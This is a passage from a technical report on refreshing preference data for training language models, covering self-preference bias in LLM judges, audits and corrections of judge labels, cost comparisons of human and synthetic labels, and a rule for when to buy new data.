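A judge's bias towards its own style, like the length bias of the reward models described earlier, doesn't cancel out as labels accumulate. Suppose a judge adds 0.3 to the reward of every response written in its own style. By the Bradley-Terry formula, those responses will win 57% of comparisons with equally good responses in other styles. With 1,000 such comparisons, the measured share has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. With 100,000, the standard error falls to 0.16 points, but the expected share remains 57%. The reward model therefore learns the size of the bonus more precisely from the extra labels, and the policy learns to write in the judge's style.

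The confusion that Roytburg and colleagues measured does less damage if the judge then chooses at random, because random choices mostly waste labels. But a confused judge may rely on superficial cues such as formatting, which would consistently bias its labels.

### What old data can't reveal

Even a judge without these biases would need new information when what people want changes. Suppose a company's old preference pairs all come from people reading answers on a screen, who usually preferred thorough ones, and the company then launches a voice assistant. The old data fit the rule that people always prefer thorough answers, but they fit equally well with people preferring thorough answers when reading and short ones when listening. A capable judge may guess the second rule from general knowledge, but it still can't tell how short these users want their answers.

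A change in guidelines is easier to handle because the developer can add the new rule to the judge's prompt and relabel the pairs. For example, people had to decide that Anthropic should stop rewarding evasive answers, but a modern judge could then have applied the new standard straight away.

Gradual changes in taste are harder to notice because nobody announces them. For example, the growing share of "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena was noticed only because visitors kept voting. A judge trained on the first few months of votes could not have predicted it.

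### Tests on the strongest models' responses

Recent judges do well when they can compare a response with known facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Sol to mark answers about obscure knowledge from Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol itself. GPT-5.6 Sol's marks matched those of human annotators 90–93% of the time and ranked the four models in the same order. It overestimated the share of complete answers by 1.4 percentage points on average, and by only 2 points for its own answers, the largest overestimate of the four.

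Judges can also handle complex work when the scoring divides it into specific steps. *SecRespond* (2026) tests how well AI agents respond after someone has broken into a computer system. A security expert and the judges scored the agents' work at 60 checkpoints, and their scores correlated at 0.96.

Synthetic labels match expert judgments less well when experts have to weigh several qualities at once. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) has language models repeat medical specialists' comparisons of answers from AI systems. The judges generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest. Average Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other, was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers.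 If there were no ties, the judges put about 73%, 63% and 40% of the pairs of systems in the same order as the specialists.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the agreement rates on facts, because systems of similar quality can easily swap ranks even if a judge is right about most individual answers. Still, the contrast fits the earlier evidence that judges transfer best to new models when there is one clear standard of correctness.

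*EuroExec* (2026) finds that the scores DeepSeek v4-Pro gives as a judge on executive decision tasks correlate better with people's scores than people's scores do with one another. But the judge overrated the best models and underrated the worst. These exaggerated gaps may do little harm in preference pairs, which record only the winner. They matter more when a developer uses the scores to filter responses or set the size of a reward. The judge's single verdict also hides disagreement among experts.

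*Reliability without Validity* finds that raw agreement rates overstated the ability of all 21 judges by 33 to 41 percentage points compared with a measure that corrects for chance. Some judges also moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks. A developer should therefore test a judge on the task it will label, using responses from the current policy.

### What mixed judges, rubrics, tools and audits can fix

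If one judge favours its own style, a developer can combine judges from several companies. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference without lowering accuracy. Some bias remained, and the quality of the judges mattered more than their variety.

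Shared mistakes explain why a panel helps less than its size suggests. If k judges' errors are equally large and each pair of judges has an error correlation of r, averaging their scores leaves

remaining error variance = r + (1 − r)/k

as a share of one judge's. With five independent judges it is 20%, but with r = 0.5 it is 60%, and no number of extra judges can bring it below 50%. Another option is to reserve one model family for evaluation and never train on its output. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends this but warns that different families learn from much of the same text, so the bias may persist.

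Rubrics replace an overall impression with specific questions. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, self-preference was much smaller with rubrics than with direct comparisons, but it persisted even when the criteria were as objective as "no commas". Some judges were over 50% more likely to mark a failed requirement as met if the response was their own. On medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Broad criteria may not help at all. Ansari and colleagues gave their judges five, including accuracy and completeness, and found about as much self-preference with them (1.22 positions) as without them (1.26).

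For code and other checkable work, the best remedy is to let the judge use tools. When Pombal and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict whether programs would pass particular tests, it was right 97% of the time. But it was about 20 times as likely to miss a failure in its own code as in code from unrelated models. Running the tests would have avoided all of these errors. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that reach verdicts through explicit checks like these. Search engines can help judges check facts, but no tool can measure whether a worried patient will find an answer reassuring.

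Small human audits can catch errors that the other methods miss. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes an audit of a judge that was about to score five new models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The researchers labelled 105 responses selected before they saw the judge's verdicts, plus 45 chosen to be difficult or unusual. When a newer version of one model came out, they labelled another 21. If a judge agrees with people 90% of the time, an estimate of that rate from 105 labels has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a serious failure but not a small decline.

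A developer can also use an audit to correct the judge's results. Li and colleagues adjusted a judge's scores using a separate set of examples, which cut its bias towards related models from 17.8 to 7.3 percentage points. Simply changing the prompt didn't help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of correct and mistaken approval into the estimate of a model's quality. In its simplest form, such a correction is

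true share of good responses = (share the judge approves − f) / (t − f)

where t is the share of good responses that the judge approves and f is the share of bad ones. Suppose an audit finds that t is 95% and f is 30%. If the judge approves 82% of a model's responses, the corrected share is 80%.

The correction itself can go stale. Suppose a newer model also gives good responses 80% of the time, but its bad ones are more persuasive and the judge approves half of them. The judge now approves 86% of all responses, and the old correction wrongly estimates that 86% are good. The developer would see a 6-point improvement that hadn't happened. The audit therefore needs fresh human labels whenever the policy changes substantially, even if the judge stays the same.

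## What does each way of refreshing the data cost, and how should a budget be split?

At crowdworker prices, a human-labelled preference pair costs roughly 70 to 130 times as much as a synthetic one. With a small budget, it makes sense to have models write and label the new pairs and to spend most of the money on having people check a sample of the labels. Human labels can improve results further, but mainly when a developer buys thousands of them or uses them for the pairs that models mislabel.

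### Equal dollars

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data by spending the same amount on each. They trained three open base models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) to give helpful answers and to summarise Reddit posts. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses in a dataset, then trained it on the preference pairs with DPO. A language-model judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained models' responses with the preferred responses in existing human-labelled test sets.

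The team priced a human pair at $1.30 and a synthetic pair at $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation. For helpfulness, $400 bought 307 human pairs or about 39,000 synthetic ones. Budgets for both kinds ranged from $100 to $1,000, with an additional $13,000 budget for human data.

With synthetic data, win rates came close to their peak within $200–400. Spending more sometimes lowered them. Olmo's helpfulness win rate, for example, fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000. Models trained on HelpSteer3's human labels barely improved on their untrained versions at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, which bought 10,000 pairs, they beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo.

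On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data, and small amounts made Qwen worse. Its win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% after training on 230 human pairs, and it needed about 6,000 pairs to get back to 41%. With 12,000 pairs, which cost $15,600, it reached 53%, still well below its best result with synthetic data.

Human datasets also differed in quality. Training on pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, made all three models worse. Anthropic's HH-RLHF pairs did better but still fell short of HelpSteer3, even though the helpfulness test came from Anthropic's data.

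### What the experiment can't tell us about refreshing

Banerjee and colleagues took their human labels from existing datasets, so the human and synthetic data differ in who wrote the responses as well as who labelled them. The human summarisation dataset dates from 2020, while the synthetic summaries came from a version of Llama 3.1. Part of the synthetic data's advantage may therefore come from its newer responses. In a real refresh, people would label new responses too, which this experiment did not test.

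The helpfulness test is also easy, because a model wins by beating responses that Anthropic collected in 2022. A model that already wins 88% of the time has little room to show improvement, so some of the early plateau may come from the test rather than the data. The synthetic conversations had a further advantage, because the team used an Anthropic conversation as a style example and filtered the results to match the lengths in Anthropic's data.

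The judge seems reasonable for helpfulness. It agreed with two of the researchers on 72% and 76% of 50 comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 80%. The researchers agreed with each other on only 60% of summary comparisons, so the summarisation results rest on a less reliable standard.

All the synthetic responses came from one 8-billion-parameter model, and a stronger generator might raise the limit on what synthetic data can achieve. The team also bought data only once for each model, so the results don't show whether a second or third synthetic refresh would keep helping as the policy improves.

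### Almost all the synthetic money went on repeated votes

Generating the helpfulness conversations cost $15.56 and judging them cost $1,052.67. Judging was expensive because the judge, Qwen3 32B, voted 32 times on every pair. Judging made up 98.5% of the cost for helpfulness and 99.4% for summarisation.

On an average helpfulness pair, 91.9% of those votes matched the majority, so a single vote would usually have produced the same label. Two votes, one for each order of the responses, would have cut the cost to about $0.0008 per pair while still guarding against a preference for whichever response comes first. The developer could then pay for more votes only when those two disagree.

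Lambert's rule of thumb in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data have low noise and high bias. The extra votes are therefore a poor investment, because repeated votes reduce noise, which is the smaller problem for a model's labels. The money would probably do more good spent on a stronger judge or a human check. Lambert puts the price of one judgement from a frontier model at under a cent in 2026, about what Banerjee and colleagues paid for 32 votes from Qwen.

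The $1,068 total for the helpfulness data also excludes training. The team's experiments used about 9,650 GPU hours in all, which would cost more than both synthetic datasets together even at a hypothetical 50 cents an hour.

### What human comparisons cost in 2026

The $1.30 price is a rough estimate. Banerjee and colleagues based it on a 2022 Anthropic project that spent at least $60,000 on about 45,000 samples in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses. Their conclusions held at any price from $1.00 to $1.60, but Lambert reports that a piece of human preference data costs from about $1 to more than $10.

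Very simple choices can be cheaper. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1.45 to answer 20 two-way questions about bargaining, or about 7 cents per question. However, the survey took them 26 minutes on average instead of the expected 10, so they earned $3.33 an hour. At the intended $8.70 an hour, each choice would have cost 19 cents.

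Code comparisons cost more because annotators have to read the code. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) reports paying annotators about €15 an hour. At an estimated six pairs an hour, with written reasons, each pair costs about €2.50. For legal work, *JudgmentBench* (2026) gives typical rates of $100 to $150 an hour for annotators recruited through a data company. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to compare two documents, each judgement costs about $17 to $25.

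These prices are for one person's judgement, but Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA collected at least three for every HelpSteer3 pair. At $1.30 each, three judgements cost $3.90, so the 10,000 pairs in the equal-dollar experiment would have cost at least $39,000, three times the assumed budget. Human data of HelpSteer3's quality is therefore probably even further behind per dollar than the experiment suggests.

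### Mixing the data and correcting the labels

Banerjee and colleagues also tried splitting $13,000 between the two sources, with 95–99% of the money going to human data. For helpfulness, the 95% split buys about 9,500 human pairs and 64,000 synthetic ones, which is almost as much human data as in the all-human run and more synthetic data than the models needed to reach their peak. Yet almost every mixture did worse on average than the better single source. With Llama on summarisation, mixtures won 52–56% of comparisons, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone.

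A shortage of either kind of data can't explain this. The team suggests that each source may dilute the other. The human and synthetic pairs differed in topic, length and style, and the models trained on both at once. Training on one source and then the other might work better, but the team didn't test this. It did work better for Zephyr, which trained on UltraFeedback's pairs before its own.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used human labels to correct a model's labels on the same pairs, so the human work didn't introduce a different set of responses. Their method works as follows:

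1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. The developer trains a reward model on those labels and ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o.
3. Where the agreement is strong, the developer keeps GPT-4o's label. Where the reward model strongly disagrees, the developer reverses it.
4. People label some of the remaining low-ranked pairs, where GPT-4o's mistakes are most common.
5. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels, repeated several times in the data, and the most trustworthy machine labels. The cycle then returns to step 2.

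The final reward model relabels the whole dataset for DPO. The table shows how often the resulting policies beat a model without preference training, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The targeted and random versions used the same number of human labels, 6% of the total for HH-RLHF and 7% for Reddit summaries.

| Source of the labels | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
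| GPT-4o, with people labelling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling targeted pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeting accounted for most of the benefit on both tasks, but how the developer used the labels also mattered. In tests on HH-RLHF, the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7% over five rounds. Accuracy reached only 75.8% when the team neither repeated the human labels nor removed doubtful machine labels.

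These results may be somewhat optimistic. On HH-RLHF, the final reward model agreed with 91.8% of the human labels in the test set, whereas Le and colleagues' reward models, trained on the helpfulness half of that dataset, reached about 72%. The labels that Xu and colleagues treated as correct were therefore probably more consistent than ordinary crowdworkers' choices. Labeling 6% of a large dataset is also still a lot of work, about 9,700 pairs if Xu and colleagues used all 162,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF. Their results don't show that 600 labels would work as well for a dataset of 10,000.

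### A small human-checked set and millions of machine labels

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used a similar approach on a collection of 40 million existing pairs. Annotators first checked a small set. The team trained a reward model, found the human-checked pairs that it got wrong, and searched the unchecked pool for similar ones. Several language models, shown up to eight human-labelled examples, then labelled those pairs. After eight rounds, the team filtered the rest of the collection with its reward models and no further human work. Language models settled some of the disagreements.

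In tests on the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points compared with using them unaided. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the starting set brought almost no improvement.

The quality of the human work also made a big difference. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators had guidelines written for each pair, and to 3.2 when they could also use search engines and language models. A developer may get more from 1,000 careful labels than from several thousand quick ones, though NVIDIA's concern about annotators copying a model's opinion still applies.

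Liu and colleagues estimate that each human label cost between $0.10 and $0.70, but this is a low figure because some of the researchers labelled pairs without pay. They propose budgeting with a simple sum:

budget = (human price × human labels) + (guided machine price × guided labels) + (filtering price × filtered pairs)

They illustrate it with a budget of $50,000 and prices of $0.50 per human label, $0.05 per guided machine label and $0.01 per filtered pair. Half the money buys 50,000 human labels. They suggest spending the other half on 500,000 guided labels plus several million filtered pairs, but the guided labels alone would use up all $25,000. Splitting that half equally would buy 250,000 guided labels and 1.25 million filtered pairs. Half the budget would then pay for human labels on about 3% of the pairs.

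This method improves the labels but leaves the responses as old as they were, so it doesn't show how well the human-checked examples would guide judges of a newer policy's responses. The team's earlier paper, *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), gives a reason for caution. To prepare the dataset from which the project started, the team used a reward model called ArmoRM, which often scored responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama above those from 70-billion-parameter ones. They suspected that ArmoRM was misjudging the larger models because their responses differed from its training data. They corrected for this by subtracting 0.1 from the smaller model's scores, without testing what the best correction would be. Human labels on a few hundred of the pairs would have given them a firmer basis for the number.

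### Sending each pair to the right labeller

Developers can also decide for each pair whether a person or a model should label it. In 2024, Miranda and colleagues proposed a router that assigns preference pairs this way. Lambert concludes from such work that sending a set of difficult pairs to people and most of the rest to models gives the best results on broad tests.

Some routers come with statistical guarantees. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sends each item to a fast language model, a slower reasoning model or a human expert, depending on how uncertain the models are. It sets the two cut-off points so that the overall error rate very probably stays below a chosen limit, and the paper reports a 78.51% cut in annotation costs. In one test in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025), using GPT-4o alone saved about 14% of the expert labels and using Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone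 saved about 8%, while routing items between the two saved about 42%.

Both methods are for general labelling tasks, where each item has a correct answer. Savings are likely to be smaller for preferences, because people often disagree and a judge can be confident and still make the same mistakes as the policy. A router tuned on old responses may send the wrong pairs to people once the policy changes, so updating its cut-offs also takes fresh human labels.

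Researchers agree less about whether to choose pairs by how informative they seem. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a system that generates several responses to each prompt, estimates their rewards and the uncertainty in those estimates, and uses both to select two responses for labelling. Lin (2026) reports in *ActiveDPO* that choosing pairs with the model being trained gave better results than existing methods. But *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) finds little advantage over random choice when modern models train with DPO on their own fresh responses and a language model does the labelling.

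These findings don't necessarily conflict with the success of Xu and colleagues, who looked for pairs that were probably mislabelled and then paid for better labels. Selecting pairs for the same cheap judge saves only a fraction of a cent per pair and can't correct the judge's errors. A developer could start by choosing pairs at random for machine labelling and use targeted selection for human labelling.

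Human labels are also more useful when the responses being compared express different values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that four responses sampled in the usual way included one reflecting traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking one model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. This change adds almost nothing to the cost, and without it annotators may be paid to choose between responses that express the same values. However, some of the responses may be unlike anything the policy would normally write.

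### Cutting the cost of generation

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, reduce the cost of regenerating responses by choosing promising prompts before generating anything for the rest. Their 2026 method, DOTA, estimates how much a pair of responses would change the current policy, using only the probabilities the policy assigns to them. It can then skip pairs that the policy already separates, which would contribute little to DPO training.

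DOTA cut compute to about a third on three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with no loss of performance across 13 tasks. The method reduces the compute needed for regeneration, but it doesn't make the labels more reliable, because a reward model supplied them.

The saving would be tiny in Banerjee and colleagues' setup, where generation cost $15.56. It matters more when the policy is large, its responses are long, or the developer samples many responses per prompt every few training steps.

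### A plan for 10,000 pairs

The table shows what four plans would cost a developer who wants 10,000 new pairs for a chat model. It uses Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness prices for synthetic pairs and two prices for human labels, with one person labeling each pair.

| Plan | Human label at $1.30 | Human label at $10 |
|---|---|---|
| People label all 10,000 pairs | $13,000 | $100,000 |
| Models write and label all 10,000 pairs | $102 | $102 |
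| Synthetic pairs, with people checking 500 at random | $752 | $5,102 |
| Synthetic pairs, a random check of 500, and 600 targeted corrections | $1,532 | $11,102 |

The synthetic-only plan is already common. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers of an open model family kept the prompts from an existing preference dataset and discarded its responses and labels. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote new responses throughout training, and a judge picked the good and bad ones. The 70-billion-parameter model first trained on responses from a pool of 24 models, then on its own.

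For most developers, the audited plan is a better starting point. If people agree with the judge on 80% of the 500 pairs, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 3.5 points either way. Because the previous refresh's audit has sampling error too, agreement would have to drop by about 5 points between refreshes to stand out. Doubling both audits to 1,000 pairs would reduce the detectable drop to about 3.5 points and add $650 to each refresh.

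An agreement rate of 80% is best judged against how often people agree with each other, which was only 60–80% of the time among the researchers who checked the judge for Banerjee and colleagues. It is worth paying $130 to have a second person label 100 of the audited pairs to see how much agreement is possible.

The audit must use a random sample. Pairs that the developer selects because the judge probably got them wrong are useful for correcting labels, but they would make the judge look far worse than it is, so the last plan in the table includes both a random audit and targeted corrections. Its 600 corrections match the 6% share that Xu and colleagues used, and would test targeting on a small dataset. Measuring the finished policy still requires human labels, even with a large synthetic set, because a judge no better than the policy can at most halve the number needed.

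Human annotation takes time as well as money. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At that rate, 500 pairs would take about a day and 10,000 about a month, by which time a fast-moving project may have replaced the policy that generated them.

Synthetic preference data will cost more for policies that write long answers. Banerjee and colleagues' conversations averaged 180 tokens after filtering, and a judge takes longer to process two detailed reports. Using fewer votes could offset much of that increase.

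### When to refresh

A developer should refresh the data when the expected loss from another training cycle on the old data is greater than the cost of the new data. As a rough formula:

refresh if (1 − s) · g · v > C

The developer needs to measure or estimate four quantities:

- **s** is the share of signal that the old reward model retains on the current policy's responses, from the staleness test described earlier.
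- **g** is the improvement that a training cycle on fresh data normally brings, such as the rise in the policy's win rate with human judges.
- **v** is what one point of that improvement is worth to the developer. If this is hard to price, the cost of gaining a point in some other way, such as by training a larger model, is a reasonable substitute.
- **C** is the full cost of the new data, including generation, labelling, audits, staff time and any retraining of the reward model.

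Suppose the old reward model retains half its signal, a fresh cycle normally adds 4 points, and each point is worth $1,000. Another cycle on old data would then lose about 0.5 × 4 × $1,000 = $2,000 of improvement, which is enough to justify the audited synthetic plan at $752 but not 10,000 human labels at $13,000. If each point were worth $10,000, the loss would be $20,000 and either plan would pay for itself. Human labels would still be the better purchase only if they added about 1.2 points or more beyond the audited synthetic plan, because they cost $12,248 more.

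The formula assumes that the policy's gain shrinks in proportion to the reward model's signal and that the new data would restore all of it, but neither is certain. Before an expensive purchase, the developer can run a pilot by training one copy of the policy on old pairs and another on an equal number of new ones, then asking people to compare the results. Stale data can also do harm, as with version 12 of Meta's character chat model, so a developer with many users should add the probability of a bad release times its cost to the left side of the formula.

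Deciding whether to refresh purely synthetic data can cost more than refreshing it. Checking 500 labels costs $650, while regenerating all 10,000 pairs costs $102, so it is simplest to regenerate in every training cycle and use the formula only for human work. A limit on the amount of synthetic data is still useful, because adding more made Olmo worse. Liu and colleagues suggest stopping when another million filtered pairs adds less than a chosen amount, such as 0.3 points, to the average benchmark score.

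Banerjee and colleagues also found that the share of responses ending mid-sentence is a nearly free warning sign. When Olmo's helpfulness win rate fell at $1,000, this share rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. A sharp rise justifies a full evaluation, but a steady share doesn't rule out a problem. The measure is also less useful for models trained on human Reddit summaries, because those summaries often leave out the final full stop.

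What the developer should buy depends on what has changed since the last refresh:

| What the developer finds | What to buy |
|---|---|
| The policy has changed, but the judge agrees with people as often as before | New responses with machine labels |
| The judge agrees with people less often, but people still agree with one another | Targeted human corrections, or a better judge |
| People agree with one another less often too | Second opinions on a sample, to find out whether the responses are nearly tied or the guidelines unclear |
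| Users are asking for different things | New prompts, then new responses to them |
| The standard for a good response has changed | Human labels under the new standard, for testing the judge before it relabels the rest |
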